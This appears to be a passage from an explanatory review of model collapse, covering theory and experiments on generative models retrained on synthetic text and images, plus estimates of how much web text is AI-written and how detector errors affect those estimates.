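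The constant π²/6 also appears in the bell-curve loop. Kazdan and colleagues prove that if the data accumulate in batches of *n*, the average variance settles at sin(π/√*n*)/(π/√*n*) times the original. With 100 samples per batch, that is 98.4%. The remaining 1.6% is the expected squared error of the mean, as a fraction of the original variance, and is almost exactly π²/6 times that error after the first batch.

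### Errors that all point the same way

The bound depends on errors being random and averaging out to zero. If every generation instead adds the same small error *b* in the same direction, the contributions under accumulation are *b*, *b*/2, *b*/3 and so on, and their sum grows without limit.

Kazdan and colleagues report that with the simplest version of kernel density estimation, the loss on real data can grow without limit even when data accumulate, although very slowly. Kernel density estimation describes a dataset by placing a small bump on every data point and adding the bumps together. Sampling from it amounts to picking an old point and moving it at random by about the width of a bump, so each generation spreads the data out a little more and none pulls them back together. The loss stays bounded if the bumps get narrower fast enough as the pool of data grows, because the added spread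 then shrinks too.

Sampling from a language model at a low temperature introduces a systematic error, because it favours common tokens in every generation. In the TinyStories runs at temperature 0.3, accumulating data held the loss at 1.75 in the fourth generation, but an error that grows logarithmically would hardly show by then. The error also might not be visible in the average loss if it mainly affected rare material.

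### Stable, but no better than the first batch

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, derive the π²/6 again for a learner that estimates the mean of almost any distribution by averaging everything in the pool. This learner's variance rises towards 1.64 times its original value, while the variance of a learner that uses only the first, real batch stays the same. If no new real data arrive, the synthetic data only make the estimate worse. Giving more weight to the first batch also helps when a small amount of new real data arrives, as long as the synthetic share is close enough to 100%.

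*From Collapse to Improvement* (Bakshi and Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a simple language model that records how often each token follows a given context. They state that accumulating data cannot improve performance over the generations, and that improvement requires fresh information from the true distribution.

Accumulated data lowered the loss in the TinyStories table because a neural network has not extracted all the information in its real data after a single pass. Further training can improve it, even on text that contains nothing new. Counting, by contrast, already extracts everything the real data contain about these frequencies. Synthetic data can also help in kernel density estimation. In some of the runs by Kazdan and colleagues, accumulated synthetic points gave a lower loss on held-out data than the real points alone, because they filled gaps between the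 real points. Synthetic data can thus compensate for a learner's poor use of its real data without adding information to those data.

### A fixed training budget

Accumulation also requires more computation with each generation, because the twentieth model has to train on twenty times as much data as the first. Computing budgets might not keep pace with the supply of synthetic text. Kazdan and colleagues therefore tested a compromise in which all data stay in the pool, but each generation trains on a random sample of fixed size. The share of real data in that sample shrinks as synthetic data are added to the pool.

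They tested this with bell curves, kernel density estimation, linear regression, instruction fine-tuning and pretraining on TinyStories. In all five, the loss on real data rose faster than with full accumulation and more slowly than with replacement. It usually levelled off at a higher value than with full accumulation.

The levelling off makes sense in the simple cases. A small sample adds error to every model, but the model's output then enters a large pool, where the *i*th batch still makes up only 1/*i* of the total, so most of the added error doesn't carry over to later models. Kazdan and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget still avoids collapse, by which they mean models becoming useless.

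The review by Xie and Hu cites a proof that stability depends on keeping a high enough proportion of real data. But the error in the accumulating loop stays bounded even without a high proportion, so the proportion can't be the only thing that matters. Kazdan and colleagues tried to separate its effect from that of the amount of real data by fine-tuning the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on many mixtures of real and synthetic examples. After suitable transformations, the number of real examples alone explained 59% of the variation in test loss, and the proportion of real examples alone explained 34%. Each still had a clear effect when they controlled for the other.

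Adding about 1,000 synthetic examples lowered the loss when there were 1,024 or fewer real ones. With more real examples, adding synthetic ones almost always raised the loss, and removing all the synthetic examples could lower it more than doubling the real ones. These results come from one model, one dataset and a single round of generation, so the threshold of about 1,000 real examples is unlikely to apply in other settings.

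### One stray sample

*When Models Don't Collapse* shows by construction that a loop can fail quickly even though it keeps all its data. Barzilai and Shamir point out that the regression results concern models that label existing inputs, whereas a language model has to generate the whole example. Their own work covers generative models.

In the simplest construction, the real data are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The model has a parameter, also called α, that moves a little probability to the interval between 2 and 3. Half of that probability sits in a narrow spike whose position is adjustable, and the spike gets much narrower as α grows.

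The first model trains on *n* real points and sets α to about 1/(2*n*), which is nearly the correct value of zero. It then generates *n* synthetic points, and there is about a one in five chance that at least one lands between 2 and 3. If that happens, the next model can place the spike exactly on that point. A very narrow spike gives the point an enormous probability density, so maximum likelihood now gives a much larger α, even though all the real data are still in the training set and none of them lie near the spike. The second model is badly wrong, and a larger *n* doesn't help, because for every *n* there is a spike narrow enough to have this effect.

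The construction depends on a model in which a tiny change to a parameter can greatly change the output. The proof that accumulation works rules this out by requiring the log-probabilities to vary smoothly with the parameters. Barzilai and Shamir believe that neural networks mostly meet their conditions, at least approximately. The hardest condition to defend is that every small change to the parameters must measurably change the distribution, because large networks usually have many parameter settings that behave almost identically. So the theorem makes rapid collapse under accumulation look unlikely for language models, but doesn't exclude it.

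### New real text in every round

In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) study a loop like Turgeman and Tirer's, which keeps adding new real data to the pool, but for a much wider range of models. They call it contaminated recursive training and keep the share of real data in each round's new data constant.

Their theorem covers any learning method whose distance from the truth shrinks at least as fast as 1/*N*^*p* given *N* real examples. If a fraction *r* of each round's data is real, the distance after *t* rounds shrinks like 1/*t*^*p* or 1/*t*^*r*, whichever is slower. When *p* = 1/2, a typical value, contamination does not change the rate as long as more than half of the new data are real, which agrees with Turgeman and Tirer's result for bell curves. Amin and colleagues find the same threshold when they estimate a mean.

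The real data must also be representative. If they always come from the same biased source, the loop converges to the biased distribution. If the bias shrinks to zero over time, the loop converges to the true distribution, but no faster than the bias shrinks.

Wang and colleagues tested the idea on a pretrained GPT model with 125 million parameters, about the size of the one in the *Nature* experiment. They fine-tuned it for 50 rounds on roughly a million tokens per round from WikiText-103, a larger collection of Wikipedia text. When the training data included no real text, the variety of word sequences in the model's output fell almost to zero and its perplexity on real text got steadily worse. When 10% of the data was real, the output kept most of its variety and perplexity kept improving.

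In the *Nature* experiment, keeping 10% of the original text still led to a slight decline. One likely reason for the difference is that Shumailov and colleagues drew their 10% from the same small collection every time, while in each round Wang and colleagues used about 100,000 tokens of real text that the model had not yet trained on.

The theorem and the experiment don't quite match, however. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their theory doesn't directly cover cross-entropy, the loss language models normally use. In the experiment, they also carried the parameters forward and trained them once on each new batch, rather than retraining a model on the whole pool. They reasoned that the earlier data had already influenced the parameters.

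Bakshi and Chakraborty calculate exactly what happens if old data don't stay in the pool, for their token-counting model. Each round uses *n* tokens, of which an average share *r* is freshly drawn from the real source and the rest comes from the latest model. The expected squared error of the first model is *R*₀, and the error eventually settles at

*R*₀ / (1 − (1 − *r*)²(*n* − 1)/*n*).

With 10,000 tokens per round, the final error is 1.3 times the first model's error (*R*₀) if half the tokens are real, 5.3 times if 10% are, and 50 times if 1% are. With no real tokens, it is 10,000 times *R*₀, because the model ends up always predicting the same token. Bakshi and Chakraborty define collapse as any final error above *R*₀, so all four loops collapse.

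The error goes to zero if the rounds keep getting larger and the share of real data stays above some fixed level. The share can even fall in proportion to 1/*t* if the rounds grow in proportion to *t*².

A filter that detects synthetic text could raise the share of real text. Suppose 10% of the new text is real, and a detector wrongly discards 10% of the real text and lets through 20% of the synthetic text. One third of the remaining text is then real. But the more closely a model imitates real text, the more mistakes even the best possible detector must make.

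### When most of the labels repeat the last model's mistake

A high share of synthetic data slows the learning of an average but doesn't prevent it as long as real data keep arriving, because each real data point moves the estimate slightly towards the true value. In classification, a high share can do more harm. Amin and colleagues consider a learner that has to find a cut-off on a line, with points labelled 0 on one side and 1 on the other. In every round, new points arrive, some with the true label and the others with the label the previous model would give them. The learner uses the standard approach, empirical risk minimisation, and picks the cut-off that disagrees with the fewest labels in the pool.

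They prove that this learner can get stuck when more than half of the new labels come from the model. Where the previous model is wrong, most of the new labels repeat its mistake, so the cut-off that fits the most labels keeps the mistake, even though true labels continue to arrive in every round.

The data still contain the information needed to correct the error. The true labels in this setup have no noise, so a new label that contradicts the previous model must be a true one. A learner with access to its predecessors' predictions could look for such contradictions instead of following the majority of labels. Amin and colleagues construct two algorithms that may use the earlier models as well as the data, and prove that the algorithms' error goes to zero however heavy the contamination. The proofs ignore how much computation the algorithms need. Real labels also contain mistakes, so in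 practice a contradiction would be evidence, but not proof, that the earlier model was wrong.

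## Image generators trained on their own pictures

The effects of training a model on its own output are easier to see in pictures than in text, because researchers routinely score an image generator's quality and variety separately. A generator that produces only excellent portraits of the same person scores well on quality but badly on variety. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (2024; first version July 2023), Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues used such scores to compare three ways of combining real and generated pictures. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, by analogy with mad cow disease. Alemohammad and colleagues also note that LAION-5B, a collection of web images used to train the generator Stable Diffusion, already contained the output of several older generators.

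### Three loops

The fully synthetic loop is the replace regime, where every model after the first trains only on generated pictures. In the synthetic augmentation loop, the original real pictures stay in every training set. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on newly collected real pictures as well as generated ones.

The main experiments used two kinds of generator. The first, StyleGAN2, is a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces pictures while a second learns to tell them from real ones. Alemohammad and colleagues trained it on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 photographs of faces, shrunk to 128 × 128 pixels. The second was a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from pictures and makes a new picture by starting from pure noise and removing it in small steps. They trained it on the 60,000 handwritten digits of MNIST. For every generation, they trained a new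 network from scratch.

They used three scores. For the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a recognition network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the score is the distance between a bell curve fitted to the real lists and one fitted to the generated lists. Lower is better. Precision is the share of generated pictures that lie close to real ones, and measures quality. Recall is the share of real pictures that lie close to generated ones, and measures diversity. Alemohammad and colleagues published the scores as graphs, which show these trends:

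| Loop | Generator | Choice of pictures | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully synthetic | Faces and digits | Random | Rises | Falls | Falls |
| Fully synthetic | Faces and digits | Typical ones favoured | Rises | Holds or rises | Falls faster |
| Fixed real data | Faces | Random | Rises more slowly | Falls more slowly | Falls more slowly |
| Fixed real data | Digits | Typical ones favoured | Rises more slowly | Can rise | Falls more slowly |
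| Fresh real data | Digits | Random | Settles | – | – |

### Favouring typical pictures

People usually post the generated pictures that came out well, and these tend to be the typical ones. Developers also build a similar preference for typical pictures into the generators. StyleGAN2 has a "truncation" setting that pulls every picture towards the average, and diffusion models have "guidance", which makes pictures match the requested label more closely but reduces variety somewhat.

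Alemohammad and colleagues call this sampling bias and describe it with a single number, from 1, where the program samples without bias, to 0, where it produces only the most typical pictures. For a bell curve, a setting of *b* means multiplying the variance by *b* before sampling.

A small example shows how quickly the choices add up. Suppose that the dogs in a set of real photographs have an average height of 50 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, and that heights follow a bell curve. A generator learns this curve perfectly. Its users discard any picture of a dog more than two standard deviations from the average, which is fewer than one picture in twenty. The next generator fits a bell curve to the remaining pictures, and its users apply the same rule to the new curve. With unlimited pictures, so that there is no sampling error at all, each round multiplies the standard deviation by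 0.88:

| Model | Standard deviation | Heights that users keep | Dogs over 65 cm, before selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 cm | 30–70 cm | 6.7% |
| 2 | 8.8 cm | 32–68 cm | 4.4% |
| 3 | 7.7 cm | 35–65 cm | 2.6% |
| 6 | 5.3 cm | 39–61 cm | 0.2% |
| 11 | 2.8 cm | 44–56 cm | 3 in 100 million |

Every dog in the last row is realistic, so precision would stay high, but recall would fall because the generator has stopped producing most of the dogs that exist. The standard deviation drops below a tenth of its original value after 18 rounds, whatever the sample size. In the earlier bell-curve loop, with 100 unbiased samples per round, the median run took about 450 rounds to fall that far.

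Favouring typical samples also keeps the mean closer to its true value. In the unbiased loop, the mean drifts until it is roughly one original standard deviation away. At *b* = 0.8, again with 100 samples, the curve narrows so fast that the mean typically stops after moving about a fifth of a standard deviation.

### When nobody chooses

Random sampling allows bad pictures into the next training set. In the fully synthetic loop with faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern grew stronger with each generation and was obvious after about five. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2's design may cause it. If so, it is a systematic error like the ones in the previous section: the second network learns the pattern as if it were part of a face and then adds its own.

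The digits also became unrealistic. In a two-dimensional map of the generated pictures, the ten clusters drifted away from the real digits and eventually merged, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. At *b* = 0.8, the digits were still legible in the tenth generation, but the model produced little more than one version of each, and recall was zero.

FID rose with both kinds of sampling. A developer who looked only at individual pictures would notice the first failure but might well miss the second.

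### Keeping the real pictures

Keeping the original photographs in the training set slowed the decline. For the face models, the training set also included the output of all earlier models, as in the accumulate regime, and grew by 70,000 pictures per generation. FID still rose over six generations, while precision and recall fell.

For the digits, each training set combined the 60,000 real images with 60,000 from the latest model. Precision and recall stayed at around 0.9 or higher over about ten generations, even with biased sampling. Also keeping the synthetic digits from earlier models slowed the decline further.

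Alemohammad and colleagues conclude that fixed real data only delay the inevitable. The bell curve suggests a milder outcome. Suppose that a share *r* of each large training set is real and the rest comes from the latest model at setting *b*. If the true variance is 1 and the current model's is *v*, the next model's variance is *r* + (1 − *r*)*bv*. This settles at

*r* / (1 − (1 − *r*)*b*).

With *b* = 0.8, the variance settles at 83% of its true value if half the data is real, and goes to zero if none is. Six or ten generations of a neural network are too few to show whether a decline will level off or continue.

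*Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024), a later paper with the same first author, distinguishes "mitigating" the disorder, where the error levels off at a worse value than the first model's, from "preventing" it, where later models are at least as good as the first.

### A condition for stability

Bertrand, Bose and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models*, proved that fixed real data can be enough for stability. In their loop, each round continues training the latest model on all the real pictures plus λ generated pictures for every real one. The loop is stable near the best possible model if

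λ(1 + *L*ε/α) < 1/2.

Here ε is the distance between the real distribution and the closest one that the network can represent. α measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values, and *L* measures how quickly that sharpness can change from one picture to a slightly different one. The network must be able to describe the data well, and there must not be too many generated pictures. If the network can match the data exactly, ε is zero and λ must be below 1/2, so more than two thirds of the training set must be real. If *L*ε/α is 0.25, λ must be below 0.4.

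Under this condition, if the first model is close enough to the best one, each round of training moves it closer. With ε = 0 and λ = 1/4, each round shrinks the gap to at most a third of its previous size. The theorem assumes unlimited data, but a second theorem shows that with finite data the models stay near the best one with high probability.

The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary. In the ideal case, where ε is zero, a direct calculation gives a factor of λ/(1 + λ) per round, which is below 1 however large λ is. The limit of one half therefore seems to come from the method of proof.

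Bertrand and colleagues tested EDM, a strong diffusion model, on two datasets. On CIFAR-10's small photographs, retraining was stable at every ratio they tried, up to one generated picture per real one. On 64 × 64 versions of the FFHQ faces, it was stable only for λ below 0.5. Yet they describe the faces from a model retrained on an equal mix as similar in quality to those from a model retrained only on real pictures, so FID seems to have detected a decline that was hard to see. Training only on generated pictures made the scores diverge in every case.

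Bertrand and colleagues say their theory points to a different conclusion from the one Alemohammad and colleagues reached, since stability may not require fresh data. The conflict is smaller than it sounds, because neither of the fixed-data experiments described above met Bertrand and colleagues' condition. In their terms, λ was 1 for the digits, and for the faces it reached 5 by the sixth generation. Alemohammad and colleagues also trained each network from scratch, while Bertrand and colleagues fine-tuned a model that was already good. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that accumulating data limited the damage in a variational autoencoder, another kind of image generator.

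### New pictures in every round

In the fresh data loop, a poor first model has no lasting effect. Alemohammad and colleagues trained the first digit model on either 2,000 or 3,000 real digits, and each later one on 2,000 new real digits and 2,000 generated ones. After a few generations, FID settled at the same value in both cases.

When each round of training uses new real data and discards the old, adding a moderate amount of synthetic data can help, because the latest model's samples carry some information about the discarded data. In simulations with a 100-dimensional bell curve, adding unbiased synthetic data never made the estimate worse than using the new real data alone. When sampling was biased, synthetic data helped only up to a certain ratio of synthetic to real data. That ratio was lower when each round had more real data or when the bias was stronger.

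Fresh data don't remove the bias, however, because the formula for the variance is the same whether the real pictures are old or new. With 10% real data and a slight bias (*b* = 0.97), the variance settles at 79% of its true value, and adding more data in the same proportions won't raise it. Likewise, in the simulations with 10% real data and settings between 0.9 and 0.97, enlarging the dataset eventually brought almost no improvement. In Turgeman and Tirer's loop, by contrast, any constant share of real data led to the true curve, because the synthetic samples were unbiased.

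### How errors build up in diffusion models

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, calculated how fast new real data dilute old errors. In each round, a share *r* of the training data comes from the real source and the rest from the latest model. They measure error by the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative error in the probabilities. Mixing in the real data multiplies this error by (1 − *r*)², so an error *m* generations old shrinks to (1 − *r*)^(2*m*) of its original size. Each round of training also adds a new error, because the network never learns to remove noise perfectly.

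After ten generations, 12% of an error remains with 10% fresh data, and about a millionth remains with 50%. If every generation added the same error, the total would settle at 5.3 times that amount with 10% fresh data, 1.3 times with 50% and 1.01 times with 90%. The 5.3 and 1.3 figures match those from Bakshi and Chakraborty's formula for a token-counting model. Khelifa and colleagues prove that errors shrink this way only up to constant factors and an added bias term, and only when the errors added in each generation are small and have a finite sum over all generations. They also prove that if the added errors never fall below some fixed level, the models keep returning to at least a certain distance from the truth.

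A ten-dimensional distribution made of five clusters illustrates this. After 20 generations, the clusters had dispersed with 10% fresh data, spread somewhat with 50%, and stayed intact with 90%. A test for shrinking variance would not have detected the collapse at 10%, because the outputs became more spread out.

### Noise that stays in the picture

One cause of such spreading would remain even if the network were perfect. Near the end of the process, removing noise becomes numerically unstable, so programs stop slightly early and leave a trace of noise in the picture. A second paper by the same team, Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models*, shows where this leads. (They call early stopping "truncation", but it has nothing to do with favouring typical pictures.)

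Each new model learns the noise in the generated pictures it is trained on and adds a little more. If a constant share *r* of the training data is fresh, the loop converges to a mixture of copies of the real distribution, blurred to different degrees. A share *r* of the mixture has gone through one round of blurring, *r*(1 − *r*) through two, *r*(1 − *r*)² through three, and so on. The average number of rounds is 1/*r*, or ten if 10% of the data are fresh. As *r* approaches zero, the limit approaches pure noise.

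Fine structure disappears first. For example, a distribution might have two peaks, at −1 and 1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the program stops at time 0.05 on the scale that Khelifa and colleagues use, their formula implies that the peaks merge after the twelfth round of blurring. With 10% fresh data, 31% of the final mixture comes from copies whose peaks have merged. With 50% fresh data, the share is about 0.05%.

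If the program stops a little later in each generation, leaving less noise each time, the blurring no longer compounds in the ideal case. Imperfect training adds further error, but the models still provably stay within a bounded distance of the same limit.

Noise especially damages small, compact groups. In the clothing experiment by Zhang and colleagues, random disturbances scattered typical bags away from the peak of their distribution and pushed common items into the region that the classifier labelled as bags. Counting the bags would therefore not have revealed the loss of typical ones.

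### From new pictures to copies

A generator can also stop producing anything new. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested the replace regime with a diffusion model on CIFAR-10, starting from sets of 1,024 to 32,768 real photographs. The average distance from a generated picture to the nearest picture in that model's training set fell almost exponentially over the generations. With the largest starting set, the early models produced new pictures, but after several generations the model could only copy its training pictures. With the smallest set, it copied them from the start.

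The number of pictures stayed the same, so the change can't be explained by diffusion models' known tendency to memorise small training sets. Shi and colleagues attribute it to falling entropy, a measure of how spread out the pictures are. The generated pictures gathered in many tight clumps that together still covered roughly the original range. Overall variance is a poor measure of such a change, and it correlated only weakly with the loss of novelty. Alemohammad and colleagues found a similar result with a distribution of 25 clusters, where recall tracked the disappearance of clusters better than variance did.

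Entropy correlated much more strongly with the logarithm of the distance score, at 0.91. But this correlation is weaker evidence of copying than it looks, because Shi and colleagues estimated entropy from the distances between neighbouring training pictures. If those pictures sit in tight clumps, both entropy and the distance score will be low, even if the model draws new pictures from the same clumps instead of copying. The side-by-side comparisons of generated pictures with their nearest training pictures are better evidence.

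Shi and colleagues also report the transition when old data stay in the pool and each model trains on a fixed-size sample of it. Choosing a high-entropy training subset slowed the transition and improved both quality and diversity. This approach reverses the usual preference for typical pictures, because pictures that lie far from their neighbours are more useful for training the next model.

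## AI-written text on the public web

The researchers in the experiments above knew which text came from a model, but nobody keeps that record for the web, so the amount of AI text there has to be estimated. In 2022 Europol, the European Union's police agency, estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Recent estimates are lower but range from 10% to 74%.

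### Six counts

Two of the counts cover web pages of any age. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) was made for the Pew Research Center, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) is much larger. Others cover only new material. They include a study by Dolezal and colleagues, reported by FlowingData (2026); *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, from the marketing agency Graphite; and *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content (Study of 900k Pages)* (Law, 2025), from the search-marketing company Ahrefs. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counts whole websites. Most of these samples come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the public web about once a month and supplies much of the text in language models' training data.

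| Study | AI share | Sample | What counts as AI | Detector's errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10%, July 2026 | 10,000 English pages of any age | A score of at least 0.2 out of 1 | Flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT |
| The same | 35%, July 2026 | Those pages with a date after ChatGPT's release | The same | The same |
| Visokay and colleagues | 24%, August 2026 | 5.1 million pages in all languages, from 71 crawls since 2019 | AI wrote or edited the text | The estimate corrects for them |
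| Dolezal and colleagues | About 35%, mid-2025 | Newly published websites | AI wrote the text or helped | – |
| Graphite | 50%, early 2026 | 55,400 English articles published since 2020 | AI wrote most of the article | Flags 1.4–1.8% of human articles, misses 0.1–2.0% of AI ones |
| Law | 74%, April 2025 | 900,000 new English pages, one per domain | AI wrote any part | None given |
| He and Govindan | 21%, early 2026 | 117,000 English sites archived since 2020, 15 pages each | AI wrote most of the site | Flags 0.12% of human sites, misses about 2% of AI ones |

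The age of the pages explains much of the spread in estimates. Many web pages were written before ChatGPT existed and have not changed since, so Pew Research Center's figure rises from 10% to 35% when the sample excludes them. The 35% figure is less reliable because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and Pew warns that these pages are not a random subset.

The highest figure depends mostly on what counts as AI. Law's detector classed only 2.5% of pages as entirely AI-written, 25.8% as entirely human and 71.7% as a mixture. Ahrefs reported in a separate comparison of detectors that its own tool scored three human-written texts as 2%, 6% and 0% AI, and three half-AI texts as 13%, 32% and 70%. Law doesn't say how much AI text makes a page "mixed", but if a score of a few per cent is enough, some of those pages were probably written entirely by humans.

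Graphite finds that the AI share of new articles has stayed near 50% since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues find that the AI share of all pages rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These findings seem to conflict, because if a constant half of new text came from AI, the overall share would rise towards 50% at a slowing rate. So either pages are turning over faster than before, or AI text is spreading through pages that aren't articles.

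The second explanation fits what Visokay and colleagues found about where AI text appears. They ranked domains by how many well-linked domains link to them. On the highest-ranked domains, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% on the lowest-ranked. The two lowest of their six tiers, which hold small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, account for nearly four fifths of the growth in AI text.

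### What a 1% error does to a share

Detectors make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is a human page that the detector flags, and a false negative is an AI page that it misses. If a detector flags a fraction *f* of human pages and catches a fraction *s* of AI pages, and the true AI share is *p*, then it flags

*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)

of all pages.

The Pew study used Open Pangram, a free detector that flags about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If it catches every AI-written page, about 91 of the 1,000 pages it flagged in July 2026 would be human-written, and the true AI-written share would be 9.1% instead of 10%.

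False positives matter far more when AI text is rare, inflating estimates of its share and understating its growth. On .com sites, Open Pangram flagged 1.63% of pages as AI-written in early 2023, compared with about 1.08% just before ChatGPT, so two thirds of the early 2023 flags were probably false. By 2026 it flagged 9.35% of pages, about six times the early 2023 figure. Subtracting the false positives from both figures gives a fifteenfold rise.

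Missed AI pages lower the flagged share. If Open Pangram caught only 70% of AI pages, a flagged share of 10% would mean a true share of 13%. The Pew figure would be consistent with the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimate only if Open Pangram caught 38% of AI pages.

Poor detection probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Visokay and colleagues count only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which excludes menus and login screens, while Pew lists no minimum in its method. In He and Govindan's sample, only about a third of archived pages had at least 200 tokens of English text. If half of Pew's pages were too short for the detector to flag, the AI share of the other half would be 20%, which would close most of the gap. The difference in languages doesn't help explain the gap, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages.

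Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Pangram, the company behind Open Pangram, cites a University of Chicago evaluation in *Is AI Writing the News?* (2025) that found a false-positive rate of 0.08% for its commercial detector on news. Graphite measured a rate of 1.8% for the same company's detector on articles dated before ChatGPT's release. Some of those articles may have been rewritten with AI since then, in which case 1.8% is too high.

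The estimates from Pew, Graphite, and Visokay and colleagues are not fully independent, because all three used a Pangram detector. Pew found that Open Pangram and the commercial version agreed on 96% of pages, but chance alone would produce about 90% agreement because both classify most pages as human. Visokay and colleagues added a different detector, Binoculars, for English pages. They did not count the commercial Pangram as another independent reading because its errors are too strongly correlated with Open Pangram's.

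### Has the text harmed models?

None of these counts shows that a model has become worse. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on equal amounts of text, one from a 2021 crawl and one from a 2026 crawl, but the crawls would also differ in their topics and kinds of site. Comparing a single crawl with and without its AI text would be cleaner, although the detector would remove some human text and miss some AI text.

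Such a test would need to score accuracy and diversity separately. The counts do provide evidence about the diversity of the text itself. Dolezal and colleagues found that more AI text went with less variety of meaning and a more positive tone, though not every effect they tested for was statistically significant. Bestvater and colleagues found that a list of words AI models use unusually often, such as "delve" and "tapestry", rose from 12 to 26 uses per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026 on pages published since ChatGPT's release. The construction "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. A model trained on these pages will probably pick up these habits, but the habits don't show that the pages are inaccurate.

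In the loop that Wang and colleagues studied, contamination typically slows learning only once real data fall below half of each round's new material. If Graphite is right, about half of new articles are human-written, which puts them near that threshold. The human-written share of the web as a whole is well above it.

But the web differs a lot from their loop, because people choose which AI text to publish and often edit it. This may remove mistakes, but the choosing may also favour the most typical output, as it does when people pick the generated pictures they like best. Developers then select from this text for training, though ordinary quality filters don't seem to remove AI text. He and Govindan kept only pages that passed a filter designed for cleaning training data, and still found that AI had written most of the text on a fifth of the sites.

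Where AI text appears on the web raises some concern about the tails of the data distribution. The least central tiers in Visokay and colleagues' sample include the websites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a Louisville dog-walking service and an Elks Lodge in Florida. If AI text replaces the owners' writing on such sites, the web loses some of its rarest material first. That change would barely affect a model's average test loss.

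### Models that learn from each other

A developer who collects web text today gets output from other companies' models as well as their own. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025), in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively*, tested the effect of this with three copies of OPT-350m, a larger version of the model in the *Nature* experiment. They fine-tuned the first on physics, chemistry and biology questions, the second on school mathematics and the third on school science. Over 15 generations, each copy then trained on a mixture of text from all three models, its own original questions and a public collection of books.

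When the mixture contained no synthetic text, one model had a loss of about 3 on another model's speciality, compared with about 2 for the specialist. When half the mixture was synthetic, the first model's loss also fell to about 2. It had gained some of what the specialist learned from its private data, without access to that data. When all the text was synthetic, the benefit disappeared and error rose, as in the single-model loops.

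Vu and colleagues point out that the models' scores also became more alike. Models can lose diversity while gaining accuracy. Suppose two models each estimate the average height in a city from separate samples of 100 people, then read each other's output until both settle on the midpoint of their estimates. Ignoring noise in the exchange, the expected squared error halves, because the midpoint uses all 200 people. But both models now make the same error, so a user no longer sees a disagreement that would show at least one of them was wrong.

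This experiment didn't measure how similar the models' writing was, and similar scores don't necessarily mean similar writing. Vu and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that found similar creative output across many language models, but leave open how much mutual training contributed. An obvious alternative explanation is that developers have long trained their models on the same sources, including Common Crawl and Wikipedia.

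Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, ask which models in a network will collapse. They draw an arrow from one model to another whenever the second trains on the first's output. They count real data and models that never change as stable sources. They say a model collapses if the ratio of its error to the error it would have after training on the same number of real examples grows without limit.

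Under their assumptions, the arrows alone determine which models collapse. A group of models collapses if they keep retraining on each other and no path leads into the group from a stable source. Any model that learns from that group, directly or through other models, also collapses. Every other model avoids collapse, and this includes a model trained only on synthetic text if all of that text can be traced back to stable sources.

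In one example, three models learn only from each other. A fourth learns from real data and from one of the three, and it collapses too, even if nearly all of its data are real.

This sounds worse than it is. Take the regression from earlier sections, where a model retrained only on its own output has *t* times its original error after *t* rounds. If that model supplies a share *w* of another model's data and fresh real data supply the rest, the other model's error is about

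1 + *w*²*t*

times what real data alone would give. With *w* at one half, the error doubles after four rounds. With *w* at 1%, doubling takes 10,000 rounds. Both cases meet the definition of collapse, but nobody will retrain a model 10,000 times.

The theorem also requires every arrow to carry at least a fixed share of the data, so it doesn't cover a web where the share of human writing shrinks towards zero. A "safe" model may still be wrong, since a model that stopped training years ago is a stable source and will keep passing on the same mistakes.

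The result is mildly reassuring for large language models, since their developers all train on human text and seem likely to continue. A closed group is easier to imagine in a field such as medicine, where privacy rules can prevent developers from using the original records, so they train on synthetic ones.

### Keeping a supply of human text

The simplest protection is to use old text. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, and a page in a 2021 snapshot must have existed by then, whatever date it carries. Visokay and colleagues estimate that almost none of the text was AI-written before 2022. He and Govindan used pages from 2014 as their examples of human writing. Keeping such text limits the damage that synthetic text can do, as the accumulating loops showed. But an archive that ends in 2021 contains nothing about later events, so developers still need newer pages.

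Detectors can filter AI text out of a corpus, but the results depend greatly on the detector. Suppose that 24% of a corpus is AI text. Binoculars, set to flag 1% of human text, misses 27% of the AI text in one standard benchmark, according to He and Govindan. Filtering at those rates would leave an AI share of 8%. Commercial detectors do better. At the error rates Graphite measured for Copyleaks, only 0.6% of the remaining text would be AI-written, although Graphite tested it on AI articles that no human had edited.

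In languages other than English, filtering may remove little of the AI text. Visokay and colleagues found that Binoculars caught only 15% of the AI text in their non-English tests. At that detection rate and the same 1% false positive rate, filtering would reduce the AI share from 24% to 21%.

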